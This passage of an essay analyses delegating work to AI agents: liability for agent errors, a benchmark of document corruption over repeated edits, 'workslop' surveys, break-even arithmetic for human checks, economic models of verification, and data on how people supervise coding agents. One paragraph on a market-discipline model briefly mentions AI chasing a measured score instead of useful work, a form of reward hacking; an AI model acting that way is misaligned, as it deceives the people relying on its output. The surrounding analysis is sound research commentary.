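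The law is least clear when an agent harms its own user. Bramwell (2026), in *Can You Get Your Money Back If an AI Agent Makes a Financial Mistake?*, calls the legal protections for purchases by agents "murky." In a Korean-language column, *AI가 결제하는 시대, 소비자는 무엇을 통제할 수 있어야 하나*, the law professor Park imagines a customer who wants a fully refundable hotel room for at most 300,000 won and an agent that books a nonrefundable one for 250,000 won. Whether the customer can cancel and whether the agent's operator owes compensation are separate questions, but Park thinks both depend first on what authority the customer gave the agent and what terms the service showed before payment.

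The son could face both questions if his agent paid a non-refundable deposit against his instructions. The restaurant may have done nothing wrong, so he would have to seek the money from the company behind the agent. He would also need a record of what he had asked for.

### How damage builds up

Individual cases don't show how often delegated work goes wrong. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures one kind of error, the damage a model does to documents when it edits them repeatedly.

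Laban and colleagues at Microsoft collected real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, recipes, music notation and computer code. For each document they wrote pairs of instructions, the second of which undoes the first. In one pair, a model splits a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would return the original, so any difference is damage. The model works through ten such pairs, or 20 edits, and nobody corrects its work in between.

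A program then scores the final document by comparing it with the original. It ignores harmless changes, such as writing 200 grams of butter as 0.2 kilograms, but lowers the score sharply if the 200 grams have become 800. The table gives the average score, where 100 means nothing of substance has changed. The last column gives the share of runs in which a single pair of edits lowered the score by at least ten points.

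| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a large failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96.4% |

Over 20 edits, the best three of the 19 models lost about 25% of the content on average, and the average loss across all 19 was about half. Python code was the only one of the 52 fields in which most models completed the edits with almost no damage. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 11 fields.

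Small errors can add up because each edit starts from the result of the one before. Suppose every revision of the forty-person guest list spoiled 2% of the entries that were still correct, which is fewer than one entry on average. After ten revisions, 0.98^10, or about 82%, of the entries would still be correct, which is about 33 of the forty.

But Laban and colleagues found that about 80% of the damage came from sudden, large failures. Models often returned a document almost unchanged several times, then lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single pair of edits.

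The chance of such a failure also grows with each hand-off. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed this way in 6.5% of runs during the first pair of edits, and in 38% of runs over ten pairs. If the risk were the same and independent each time, the ten-pair figure would be 1 − 0.935^10, or 49%. It was probably lower because some documents and instructions are much riskier than others. A person who checks only the first result will miss most of the large failures.

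The better models' errors are also harder to notice. Weaker models mostly deleted content, which a reader may notice because the document gets shorter, while the leading models mostly kept the content but altered it. A second model might miss these changes too, since an AI judge built on GPT-5.4 was a poor replacement for the purpose-built scoring programs.

The damage was greater in longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens but 59.9 on those of about 10,000. Removing unrelated files from the material raised its usual score from 71.5 to 77.8. Giving it tools to edit files and run code lowered the usual score slightly, to 68.3, though Laban and colleagues built only basic tools and say better ones might help.

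These scores will soon be out of date. Laban and colleagues tested a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which scored 14.7, and a March 2026 version of GPT-5.4, which scored 71.5. Newer models probably do better still. The test is also harsher than most office work, since few people have a document converted back and forth ten times without opening it. It is closer to having an agent keep a guest list or budget up to date for weeks.

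### Workslop

In 2025, the coaching company BetterUp worked with Stanford University's Social Media Lab to survey 1,150 full-time American desk workers online about what happens when unchecked AI work reaches a colleague. In *AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity*, Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues (2025) called such work "workslop" if it looks finished but does little to advance the task.

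In BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop*, 40% of respondents had received workslop in the previous month, and 53% admitted to sending it at least some of the time. Respondents estimated that it made up 15.4% of the work they received. Each instance took up an average of one hour and 56 minutes of their time, from which BetterUp calculated a loss of $9 million a year for a company with 10,000 employees. The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI ‘workslop’ is rotting companies from the inside* still cited the $9 million figure in June 2026.

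The loss is probably much smaller than $9 million. Alex Liebscher, a researcher at BetterUp, told Jacobs, a journalist writing for an accountants' magazine, that dealing with workslop took only about 20 minutes longer than if the sender had not used AI. People evidently expected to spend over an hour and a half on the same colleague's work anyway. If we count only the extra 20 minutes, the loss is about $1.5 million.

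Even that figure rests on people's memories, their guesses about work they never saw, and their judgments about whether AI had produced what they received. BetterUp also has an incentive to report a high figure, because the same document advertises its services as the remedy. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) notes that employees were writing poor memos and slides long before AI.

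The survey does show that when the sender saves time by not checking a document, the recipient spends time working out what it means. But the survey covers only work that the recipient recognised as bad, so it leaves out errors that nobody noticed, such as a wrong figure in an AI-written summary.

### Why the error rate is unknown

Charlotin's 2,334 cases don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many people used AI for a court filing and made no mistake, or made one that no one caught. Charlotin set up the database to find out whether invented material was a real problem, and he has concluded, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

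UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found errors in 17% to 33% of answers from specialised legal research tools that draw on real documents. The tools tested are now old, and lawyers catch many such errors before they reach a court.

News stories give a distorted picture because they leave out both routine successes and undetected failures. A grocery order that arrives as expected rarely makes the news, but Benning says her agent works perfectly 90% of the time, and another woman in the Mint article had an agent text the parents of her son's friends about his birthday party, with a release form and advice on clothing. Damage also goes unreported until somebody notices it. People probably catch an unusually large share of the errors in court filings, because the other side has a reason to look for them.

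For the lunch, the most important comparison is between an AI and a human assistant, but it has rarely been made. A human planner can also book the wrong Thursday or forget an allergy. The document experiment's scores measure how far the results were from perfect, and a clerk who split and merged the same accounts ten times would also make mistakes. Liebscher's figure of 20 minutes is one of the few attempts at a comparison, but it is based on people's estimates.

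The Air Canada decision contains two human errors. The tribunal added the fares of C$794.98 and C$845.38 and replaced Moffatt's correct total with C$1,630.36, which is C$10 too low. It then overstated the discounted price of the first flight by C$10. Together, the errors cost Moffatt C$20.

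## When a human check is worth its cost

Rechecking the tribunal's sums would have saved Moffatt C$20, but half an hour of a professional's time usually costs more than that. Checking everything would waste a lot of money, so anyone who delegates work to agents has to decide which pieces a person should check. The simplest way to decide uses four numbers.

### The break-even rule

A check is worth making if it costs less than the loss it will prevent on average:

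cost of the check < error rate × share of errors caught × loss per error

Suppose a planner who earns $60 an hour takes 30 minutes to check an agent's restaurant booking, so the check costs $30. She catches 70% of errors, and a spoiled lunch costs the family $2,000, so checking a wrong booking saves an average of $1,400. The check is worth its cost if the agent gets more than about 2.1% of bookings wrong ($30 / $1,400). If the agent gets only 1% wrong, the check is worth its cost only if a mistake costs more than about $4,300.

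| Agent's error rate | Smallest loss that justifies the $30 check |
|---|---|
| 10% | $430 |
| 5% | $860 |
| 2% | $2,100 |
| 1% | $4,300 |
| 0.1% | $43,000 |

As agents improve, people can stop checking work where mistakes are cheap long before work where they are expensive. At an error rate of 1%, a half-hour check is still worthwhile for a 200-person wedding but not for a sales lunch for four. Quick checks also stay worthwhile longer than slow ones. If a one-minute check of a booking's date costs $1 and catches 70% of wrong dates, it pays even when only one booking in 1,400 has the wrong date.

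Most of the son's loss isn't money, so to use the rule he has to decide how much he would pay to spare his mother a lunch that goes badly. If he would pay $10,000, the $30 check is worth buying if the agent gets more than 0.4% of bookings wrong.

The planner also has to fix the errors she finds, and she will sometimes object to a good booking. If each repair costs $200, the break-even error rate rises from 2.1% to 2.4%. If she also objects to a tenth of the good bookings and wastes $50 each time, it rises to 2.8%.

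The share of errors she catches matters more. A planner who caught only 39% of them, as the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study did, should check only if the agent gets more than 3.8% of bookings wrong.

A check can stop being worth its cost even though the work still isn't safe. Suppose a new agent halves the error rate from 4% to 2%, but its errors are subtler, so the planner catches 35% of them instead of 70%. Her check used to prevent an average of $56 in losses per booking and now prevents $14, which is less than it costs. But errors still cost an average of $40 per unchecked booking, so the family needs a different check, such as asking the son when the burial ends.

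### Finding out the error rate

Somebody has to check work to learn how often it is wrong. Because the planner misses 30% of errors, she has to review about 200 randomly chosen bookings in a row without finding an error before she can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 2.1%. At $30 each, the reviews cost $6,000. A company that arranges thousands of lunches can easily afford this, and it can then drop most of its checks until it changes models. The son arranges only one lunch, so he has to rely on somebody else's figures.

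Some bookings can also be worth checking even when the average error rate is too low to justify checking them all. Suppose 1% of all bookings are wrong, but the rate is 8% for the one funeral in ten that has a burial between the service and the meal. Each check costs $30. Checking every booking prevents an average of $14 in losses per check, while checking only those funerals prevents $112.

Even a weak AI reviewer can make a human check not worth its cost. Suppose the reviewer costs 50 cents per booking and catches 30% of errors. It pays for itself if the agent gets more than one booking in 1,200 wrong. If the agent's error rate is 3%, the reviewer lowers it to 2.1%, and the planner's $30 check then falls just short of paying for itself. The son's check keeps more of its value because he knows about the burial.

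### One check for a whole chain of steps

The break-even rule treats the lunch as a single task, but an agent completes it in several steps, and a person could check after any of them. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, study how a company should divide such a sequence between people and AI. In what they call an AI chain, the AI does several steps in a row and a person checks only the last result. In their example, a data scientist reviews a report once, and the review takes just as long whether the AI only wrote the report or also found the data and ran the analysis.

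A longer chain saves checks but fails more often, because one bad step ruins the result. When a chain fails, the person has the AI run it again and checks the new result. The average time she spends is:

time per attempt / (success rate of step 1 × success rate of step 2 × ... × success rate of the last step)

Suppose the work has ten steps, each check takes 15 minutes, and the AI gets each step right 95% of the time. All ten steps succeed in about 60% of attempts (0.95^10). If a person checks only the finished work and the AI redoes it until it passes, she spends about 25 minutes checking on average (15 / 0.60). If she also checks after the fifth step and the AI redoes only the half that failed, she spends about 19.4 minutes on each half (15 / 0.77), or about 39 minutes in total.

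| Success rate per step | One final check | Two checks |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 17 minutes | 32 minutes |
| 95% | 25 minutes | 39 minutes |
| 90% | 43 minutes | 51 minutes |
| 85% | 76 minutes | 68 minutes |

The middle check becomes worthwhile when each half of the work fails more often than it succeeds, which happens when the success rate per step is below about 87%. People can therefore lose this role rather suddenly. An improvement from 86% to 88% makes the check unnecessary, and a further improvement to 95% only reduces the number of reruns.

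These figures leave out the AI's running time and assume that both checks take equally long and never miss an error or reject good work. Demirer and colleagues' own formula lets each step have its own success rate and each chain its own time per attempt, which includes writing the instructions as well as checking the result. If the middle check took 5 minutes instead of 15, it would be worth doing at any success rate below about 94%.

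The assumption that checks are perfect matters most. If the person catches only 70% of failed chains, the average time at a 95% success rate per step falls from 25 minutes to 21, because she accepts some bad results instead of rerunning them. A manager who measured only her time would think the process had improved, even though about one in six of the results she accepted was wrong.

Demirer and colleagues also assume that each attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. That is reasonable for a slip such as a misread number. But an agent that has no information about the burial will book the lunch for one o'clock every time, and rerunning it helps only if somebody adds that information first.

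### When a person is better at one of the steps

Because a person has to check every chain of consecutive AI steps, a company may give the AI a step that a person could do faster. Suppose a task has three steps and each check takes 15 minutes. The AI always gets the first and third steps right but fails at the middle one 10% of the time, while a person can do the middle step in 5 minutes. If she does it herself, she has to check the AI's work before and after, which takes 15 + 5 + 15, or 35 minutes. If the AI does all three steps, she makes one check per attempt, and the AI tries again when it fails, so checking takes an average of 15 / 0.9, or about 17 minutes.

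This saving is available only if the steps that suit AI come one after another. In one of the paper's examples, two ten-step jobs have the same mix of steps. A person needs 5 minutes to do any step by hand and 1 minute to manage an AI attempt at it. The AI always succeeds at half of the steps but only 10% of the time at the rest, so the person does those herself. If easy and hard steps alternate, the job takes 30 minutes because she has to manage each easy step separately. If the easy steps all come first, she can manage them together as a single chain, and the job takes 26 minutes.

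Demirer and colleagues compare lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer can have AI prepare the background research, slides and examples all at once, then check them before class. A tutor needs the same kind of help in small pieces, between exchanges with the student. Arranging the funeral lunch is more like tutoring, because the agent has to keep stopping to ask the son, his mother or the restaurant something.

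The researchers tested whether scattered steps hold back the use of AI by examining 872 American occupations. They took the tasks from the O*NET database and had GPT-5-mini put them in a likely order. They used human ratings to judge which tasks suit AI, and records of conversations with Anthropic's Claude to see which tasks people use it for.

People used AI for longer runs of consecutive tasks than chance would produce, although the average run was only 1.45 tasks. Among occupations with similar shares of tasks suited to AI, people used AI less where those tasks were more scattered. A 10-percentage-point increase in the researchers' measure of scatter was associated with a drop of 1.4 to 2.3 points in the share of tasks done with AI. That estimate treats tasks as suitable even if AI needs additional software to do them. Under a narrower definition, the researchers could not detect an effect.

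In a comparison of similar tasks in different occupations, people were 4 or 5 percentage points more likely to use AI for a task if they also used it for the one immediately before or after.

This is only indirect evidence about checking, because the data doesn't record whether anyone reviewed the AI's work. People may use AI for neighbouring tasks because the tasks resemble each other rather than because one check can cover both. The order of the tasks is also a model's estimate, though ten other ways of asking for it gave similar results. The researchers don't claim to have shown that clustering causes people to use AI more.

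### Work that takes a long time to judge

So far, the person checking could tell within minutes whether the work was right. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, are more interested in work where that takes months or years. They propose this formula:

cost to verify = wage × feedback delay / experience

The delay before the outcome becomes clear ranges from milliseconds for a programming error that the computer reports at once to years for an investment in a new company. A long delay makes a check burdensome even if reading the document takes ten minutes, because the person who approves the work remains responsible for it until the outcome is clear. Experience reduces this burden because an expert can often foresee the outcome. For example, a planner who has seen mourners arrive late from the cemetery can tell in advance that one o'clock is too early.

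Experts also charge more, and Catalini and colleagues warn that their wages may rise faster than their experience. If one planner had twice another's experience and charged 2.8 times as much an hour, her checks would cost 40% more even though they took her half the time.

The model then places every task in one of four zones, based on whether AI can do it for less than a person's wage and whether the cost of verifying it fits the budget for checking. The funeral lunch includes tasks in all four zones.

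| Zone | Is AI cheaper than a person? | Is a check affordable? | Part of the lunch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial | Yes | Yes | Writing to the forty guests |
| Runaway Risk | Yes | No | Deciding where the two uncles sit |
| Human Artisan | No | Yes | Helping the widow up the steps |
| Pure Tacit | No | No | Persuading the uncles to make peace |

The son can read the message to the guests in two minutes and see whether it is right. An agent can produce a seating plan just as easily, but nobody will know whether it works until the uncles sit down three weeks later. The son can find out sooner by ringing one uncle to ask whether he would mind sitting at the next table. Similarly, Catalini and colleagues recommend that companies use tools that reveal early signs of trouble, so that a person can affordably check work that would otherwise take too long to judge.

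### Why companies skip worthwhile checks

A company usually compares the cost of a check with its own loss and leaves out its customers' losses. Suppose an agency arranges the lunch and would have to refund only $500 of the family's $2,000 loss. The $30 check then saves the agency money only if more than 8.6% of bookings are wrong. At error rates between 2.1% and 8.6%, the check would save the agency and the family together more than it costs, but the agency has no financial reason to make it.

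Catalini and colleagues argue that this gives companies a reason to use AI for work in the Runaway Risk zone. The output looks finished and passes the company's tests, while other people bear much of the harm when it is wrong. Competition adds to the pressure. For this reason, Catalini doubts that calls to restrict AI to assisting human workers will hold, according to MIT Sloan, where he works.

Catalini and colleagues favour making companies pay for the harm. If the agency were liable for the full $2,000, it would have as much reason to check as the family does. They expect companies to hire expert checkers mainly where mistakes already cost them a lot, as in healthcare, finance and defence.

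Employees can face the same temptation within a company. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who chooses how much to delegate and how carefully to check. When he delegates, he bears the cost of using the AI, checking its work, and doing the job himself if he finds an error. Suppose the job would take him five hours, worth $300, while the AI costs $5 and a check costs $30. If the AI fails 10% of the time and he catches 70% of the failures, redoing the work costs $21 on average, for a total of $56. If he doesn't check, he finds no errors to fix and his total is $5. Skipping the check saves him $51 on average, even if the company later loses far more, unless somebody traces the mistake back to him.

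Companies don't necessarily check too little. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), owners decide how much AI capacity to install and how much to spend on verification. Verification discourages the AI from chasing a measured score instead of doing useful work. If companies share no common risk, they may verify too much, and a small coordinated cut would make society better off. If they do share a risk, verification also makes losses less likely, but that benefit may or may not outweigh its effect on wages. Moving a little money from AI capacity to verification does help when the risk is shared.

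The two models disagree partly because they include different effects. Harm to customers who can't claim compensation is a reason to expect too little checking, but a regulator would need to know how large that harm is before requiring more checks.

### Where future checkers would come from

Catalini and colleagues also worry that automation will reduce the supply of people who can check. Junior employees learn to judge work by doing the routine parts of it, and companies are likely to automate those parts first. The researchers call this the Missing Junior Loop and describe it with a simple equation:

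yearly change in experience = routine work + simulated practice − share lost each year × current experience

Suppose a profession spends 40% of its time on routine work, does no simulated practice and loses 10% of its experience each year as people retire or forget. Its experience settles at 0.4 / 0.1, or 4 units. If AI then reduces routine work to 10% of people's time, experience eventually falls to 1 unit, and every check costs four times as much at the same wage.

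The fall is gradual. In this example the profession still has 2.8 units after five years, so checks cost about 40% more. A company that stops hiring juniors saves their wages immediately but faces the shortage of checkers only years later. It may also hope to hire people its competitors trained.

Senior staff can also help automate their own work. When an expert corrects an AI system's mistake, the correction gives the next system an example to learn from. Catalini and colleagues think individual experts will keep doing this because it pays well and a rival would otherwise take the money.

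One proposed replacement for junior work is simulated practice. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026) suggests that people could use AI to compress years of work experience into months. In Farsight's interview *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, Catalini advises juniors to build things with AI tools, find out what is wrong with what they built and try again.

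However, the paper concedes that if a simulator can reproduce a task perfectly, AI can also automate it. Simulated practice can therefore bring people up to the current state of knowledge but not beyond it. For example, a planner could rehearse a thousand difficult phone calls with restaurant managers, but those calls could also be used to train an AI agent.

There is still little evidence for this part of the model. Catalini and colleagues cite research that found falling demand for entry-level workers in occupations exposed to AI. That fits their account, but it doesn't show that the remaining workers have become worse at checking, a decline that would take longer to appear.

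*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) treats the loss of skill as something a company might sensibly choose. In its model, an organisation with better routine checks invests less in people's future ability to check, at least when the routine checks already catch half or more of the errors. Its expected costs fall, but if the routine checks later break down, it may catch fewer errors than if it had kept training people. An agency could reasonably accept that risk for restaurant bookings, but an airline probably should not accept it for maintenance records.

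### Weaknesses of the cost-to-verify model

Catalini and colleagues don't estimate their model from data, which limits its use, as the lunch example shows. At $60 an hour, the wage multiplied by the three-week (504-hour) feedback delay is $30,240. The formula divides this by the planner's experience, but experience has no natural unit. The check costs about $30 if we count her experience as 1,000 units and about $300 if we count it as 100. We can therefore use the formula to rank tasks by how hard they are to check, but not to decide whether a particular check is worth making.

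The model's main result is that AI's ability to do work will outgrow people's ability to check it. This follows almost directly from how the equations are set up. They divide the cost of automating a task by computing power, which can grow without limit, and the cost of checking it by human experience, which is limited. The assumption is plausible, since people have only so many hours, but the model isn't independent evidence for it.

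A cheap AI reviewer could close the gap. Catalini and colleagues include this possibility but assume that AI systems that check each other share so many blind spots that the work drifts much further from what people want. Kohli's panel of AI judges supports the idea of shared blind spots, but it doesn't show that an AI check leaves people worse off than no check. That would happen only if the AI's approval made people so careless that the harm outweighed the benefit of the errors it caught.

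The name "Runaway Risk" can also mislead, since a task can land in that zone simply because the agent is so reliable that a check isn't worth its cost. If an agent gets one lunch in a thousand wrong, the break-even rule justifies spending at most $1.40 on a check that catches 70% of errors. The planner's check costs $30, so the lunch falls in the Runaway Risk zone even though the average loss is only $2. The researchers' formula for total harm also depends on how well the AI follows people's intentions, and under it perfectly aligned agents would do no harm in any zone. A task's zone is therefore a poor guide to its danger until somebody has measured how reliable the agent is.

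A bigger problem is how the model defines human work. Once somebody finds a way to measure whether a result is right, such as a software test, Catalini and colleagues reclassify the check from verification to execution, which AI can take over. The checks left for people are by definition those that nobody has learned to measure, so no advance in AI could refute the claim that people do the unmeasured checks. If agents learned to ring the undertaker and compare the end of the burial with the restaurant's kitchen hours, for example, that check would move from people to machines and the claim would still be true.

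In the model's defence, the definition does not settle how many checks remain for people or how quickly that number falls. Researchers could measure both, for instance by recording how many minutes people spend checking each delegated task as models improve. Catalini himself expects the number of human checks to fall. In the Farsight interview, he dismisses most appeals to taste and judgement as "mostly cope" and predicts that machines will match human intuition in unfamiliar situations in less than a decade.

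Catalini said in the interview that the model applies to software first because feedback there is fastest, but that legal due diligence, financial modelling and medical triage can follow. He thinks three kinds of work are much harder to measure: frontier research, deciding what is worth doing, and work that depends on agreement between people, such as politics. Planning the lunch partly depends on such agreement, because the widow and her son may want different things.

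*Execution and Evaluation* (2026) avoids the problem of definition by counting automated checks as checks. It divides checking into a share that software can do at any scale and a share that needs people's time:

share of work checked = automated share + remaining share × (human capacity / human workload)

If software checks 20% of the work and people have time to check half of the rest, the checked share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. If agents then produce twice as much work and the number of reviewers stays the same, people can check only a quarter of the rest, and the checked share falls to 40%. If software could check 60% of the work, the checked share would be 70%, even if people still checked only a quarter of the rest.

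A company could put its own figures into this formula to see how the human share changes. The formula doesn't measure how much of the unchecked work is wrong, so a company that leaves 30% of its work unchecked may be careless, or it may have good agents whose mistakes do little harm.

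## Where people remain in practice, and why

Companies seldom publish how much of their agents' work people check. Anthropic and OpenAI have published similar data for programming and research, where they can see how often a person steps in while an agent is working.

### How people supervise coding agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) mainly studies Claude Code, the company's programming agent. By default, the agent needs permission for each action, such as changing a file, but users can switch this off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, they do so in more than 40%.

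Experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that, with experience, people stop approving every step and instead watch the agent and intervene when something goes wrong. It acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they give the agent harder tasks, which need more input.

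The agent stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The table lists the most common reasons the agent stops and the most common reasons people interrupt it, as Claude classified them.

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why a person interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply technical context or a correction | 32% |
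| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The person had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or access | 12% | The person wanted to do the next step | 7% |
| To get approval for an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

About half of the agent's stops were to get a decision or an explanation from the user. Another 23% were to get permission or access, which a company could grant in advance. A better agent could make some of the decisions itself. But missing context was also the main reason people interrupted the agent, even though software companies write down more of what they know than most families do.

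People have intervened less as the agent has improved. Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled over the same period.

Anthropic also examined about a million actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. In 73% of them, a person seemed to take part in some way. That is an upper bound, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes wrongly counted a person as involved. However, some customers may also have staff who review the work later, which Anthropic can't see. People took part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Companies should involve people more on complex tasks if mistakes there do more harm, but approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds.

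These figures have little bearing on the funeral lunch, because nearly half of the actions were software work and only 0.8% seemed impossible to undo, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion. It sells the agents and uses the results to argue against rules requiring people to approve every action.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports newer figures on tasks that the company's researchers gave to coding agents. Among the tasks that the agents completed successfully over six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of those that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

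An intervention doesn't prove that the agent would have failed without it, since a researcher may step in just to save time. The figure also leaves out tasks whose outcome was unclear, which are probably the ones where human judgement matters most. OpenAI has conflicting interests in the figure. A high intervention rate is awkward to admit in a report announcing that the company has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", but it supports OpenAI's assurance that people are still in charge.

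OpenAI's researchers no longer need each other's help with some things. They post fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and one team has ended its regular help sessions because so few people came. But they still use agents very little for high-level planning. People decide which ideas to pursue and whether to release a model, and the company might keep it that way even if an agent could make those decisions well.

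### What clients still pay freelancers for

Freelancers should feel the effect of AI early, because a client who no longer needs one can stop posting jobs. Ramp Economics Lab's *AI's First Substitution* makes this argument and reports that businesses moved spending from freelance marketplaces to AI companies between 2021 and 2025. The lab belongs to Ramp, which sells software for managing company spending.

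Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork from January 2021 to March 2026. In the work most exposed to AI, demand fell by about 7% after ChatGPT's release, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026). Freelancers' education, work history and client ratings also became less useful for predicting who got hired, while their hourly rate became more useful. According to the UCLA Anderson Review, a less experienced worker with AI can now produce work closer to an expert's, so clients treat the two as more interchangeable.

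INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* describes an earlier study which found that the best-paid freelancers lost the most work and income. This counts against the expectation that expertise will protect people.

Evidence from freelance marketplaces is more hopeful. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study with Upwork from November 2026, reports larger budgets and more hours for projects that involve AI. MakhanaMornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) reports that fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher than for similar work posted in the same month, and that hourly contracts involved about 41% more hours in their first 90 days. But the hourly rates that clients offered were only 1.5% higher.

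Upwork (2026) had earlier announced that freelancers doing AI work earn 34% more per hour than others. Both figures can be right, because the 34% seems to compare freelancers across all fields, so it probably reflects AI work being more common in well-paid ones. Upwork also found that in creative production with AI, earnings per contract fell by 13% while the number of new contracts rose by 90%.

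OpenAI sells AI, and Upwork earns money when clients hire people, so both benefit from the idea that AI creates work for freelancers. Upwork's statements to investors are more credible because they were bad news for the company. According to PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand*, Upwork cut its forecast of 2026 revenue from at least $760 million to at most $750 million and said it expected AI to automate work faster. Changes to Google's search results have also brought it fewer new clients.

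Its competitor Fiverr had 2.4 million active buyers in September 2026, down from 3.3 million a year earlier. Average spending per buyer rose 12.9% to $373, which IT Business Net's *The Future Of Work And The Laptop Lifestyle* (2026) presents as reassuring. But multiplying buyers by average spending suggests that total spending fell by about 18%.

Some of the remaining work is repairing what AI produced. PYMNTS's *Digital Freelancers Find More Work and New Pressure on Pay*, a survey report made with the staffing company WorkWhile, found that clients had asked 36.6% of digital freelancers to fix or finish AI work and 28.7% to lower their rates because AI could do the work more cheaply. Still, 45% had more work than a year before and only 15% had less. WorkWhile finds shifts for hourly workers, so it could gain if discouraged freelancers look for local jobs.

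The 36.6% figure counts a freelancer who fixed one logo the same as one who does nothing but repairs. *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says* (Southern, 2026) relays a report in The Guardian that listings for repair work rose by 87% and that clients offer little for it. Repair work shows that AI output was often not good enough, but it doesn't show that the faults came from misunderstanding people. If the faults were mostly crooked drawings and broken code, better models will remove them.

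AI agents have also tried to hire people on Upwork for tasks the agents can't finish, according to the company's chief executive, Hayden Brown, in *Upwork’s CEO on the AI agents that try to hire human workers* (Edgecliffe-Johnson, 2026). She said in March that the agents had not had much success but that she expected this demand to grow. Upwork would benefit from that growth.

### Companies that cut staff

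Klarna, a Swedish payments company, became a well-known example of replacing people with AI and then changing course. In early 2024 it announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025 its chief executive conceded that the focus on cost had lowered the quality of service, and Klarna began recruiting people again. It kept the assistant, which still handled most customer chats.

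The Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 call-centre jobs in July 2025 after it introduced a voice bot. The staff's union objected that the number of calls was rising, and in August the bank reversed the decision and admitted that the jobs had not been redundant.

Klarna found that some customers needed more than the assistant could give, whereas the bank misjudged how much work was left. Neither case shows that people will always be necessary, and both decisions concern the AI systems of 2025.

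Reversals are also a misleading sample, because a company that quietly hires fewer people doesn't have to announce it. IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026) describes how the credit insurer Coface and a research partner compared French job vacancies in the third quarter of 2026 with those from before ChatGPT. For every additional 10 percentage points of exposure to AI, growth in vacancies was 12.4% lower than in less exposed jobs in the same sector. The gap was about as large for experienced workers as for beginners, and similar gaps appeared in Germany and Sweden. Coface's economist Aurélien Duthoit suggests that companies are postponing recruitment or not replacing people who leave, though he says the data can't isolate the effect of AI.

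Large employers may also be making bigger changes. The UCLA Anderson Review cites AI-driven staffing moves at Amazon, Salesforce and JPMorgan Chase as a sign that what happened to freelancers is spreading to employees.

### Weak and strong bundles

An AI system can do much of the work in a job without replacing the worker. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) explains this by treating a job as a bundle of tasks. Employers pay for jobs rather than tasks, so the effect of AI depends on how hard the tasks are to separate. AI takes some tasks out of the job when the bundle is weak, but the tasks in a strong bundle are too hard to separate, so AI helps the worker without replacing her.

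Suppose a planner spends ten hours on each funeral lunch, six on bookings and four on talking to the family. If she can hand over the bookings with a short note, the bundle is weak, and each lunch takes only four hours of her time. Her agency then needs as many planners as before only if it sells two and a half times as many lunches. But families don't hold more funerals when the lunch gets cheaper. Demand is inelastic, meaning that a lower price brings in few extra customers, so the agency will probably employ fewer planners.

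Now suppose that every conversation with the family changes the bookings. The widow wants a different room, then a cousin decides to bring his children. If the planner needs seven hours to explain the changes to the agent and check that it has understood, she loses an hour by handing over six hours of bookings. So she keeps both tasks and uses AI to write her emails faster. Scattered steps have a similar effect in Demirer and colleagues' model of AI chains.

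In the model, though, AI can do only one of the job's two tasks. A strong bundle protects the planner from an agent that can make bookings but can't talk to families. If the agent can do both, nobody has to explain anything to it, and the difficulty of separating the tasks no longer protects the planner. Separating them can also become easier before the agent can do both. For example, an agent with access to the planner's calls would have the details about the cousin's children without a briefing.

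### Messy jobs

In Silicon Continent's *A New Year's letter to a young person*, Luis Garicano advises readers to "take the messy job", meaning one with many tasks that affect each other and are hard to specify in advance. His main example is the head of engineering at a factory, who has to choose staff and machines, negotiate with workers and superiors, and then get everything built. He argues that AI might do most of the separate tasks well, but it couldn't walk the factory floor and talk a manager into redesigning a production process.

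Garicano also uses radiology as an example. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better within five years. But a small study from 2013 found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time looking at scans, and the rest on patients, trainees and colleagues.

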